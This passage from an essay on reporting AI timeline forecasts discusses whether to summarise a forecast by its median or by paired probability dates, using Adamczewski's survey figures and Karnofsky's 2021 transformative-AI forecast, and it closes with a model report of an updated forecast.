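Adamczewski recommends not reducing a forecast to its median year if at all possible. He suggests giving two dates with their probabilities instead, which makes it obvious that the forecast is a spread of dates. For example, his pooled survey forecast says that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. He thinks rounding these dates to 2050 and 2100 loses nothing of value.

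For an even simpler summary, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This version is less helpful because, without the percentages, few readers would guess that 40% of the probability lies outside those dates.

There is still a good case for reporting the median. It is a single date, and forecasters give it most often, so it is the easiest figure to compare. It also depends little on the far tail. In the earlier analysis of the same survey, a minority of doubters pushed the 80% date for FAOL out to 2843, but the median was 2110. Karnofsky's last stated probability is two-thirds, so we would have to invent an 80% date for him. The 20% and 80% dates also don't determine the median. A forecast of 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103 could reach 50% in 2055 or 2095.

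The best summary is usually the median with a point the forecaster stated on either side, as in Karnofsky's statement. If the forecaster gave only one window, the summary should give that window and the range of medians consistent with it. Probability words should always have numbers beside them, because "likely in 2027" could mean 55% or 90%.

### A model report

A reader should be able to tell which parts of a converted forecast came from the forecaster and which came from the conversion. For Karnofsky's 2021 statement, updated to the start of 2027, a full report could read:

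> In September 2021, Holden Karnofsky gave "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He defined it as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. If it has not arrived by the start of 2027, these figures imply a median of about 2065. This estimate treats "more than 10%" as exactly 10% and spreads it evenly from 2021 to 2036. Other reasonable assumptions give medians from 2060 to 2070. After the update, there is about a 35% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never, and Karnofsky did not say how to divide that between the two. The updated figures are not his, and they do not account for other AI news since 2021.

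If a table has room for only one line, the entry could be "Karnofsky, 2021 forecast of transformative AI: stated median 2060; 2060–2070 if updated to 2027; about one-third after 2100 or never."
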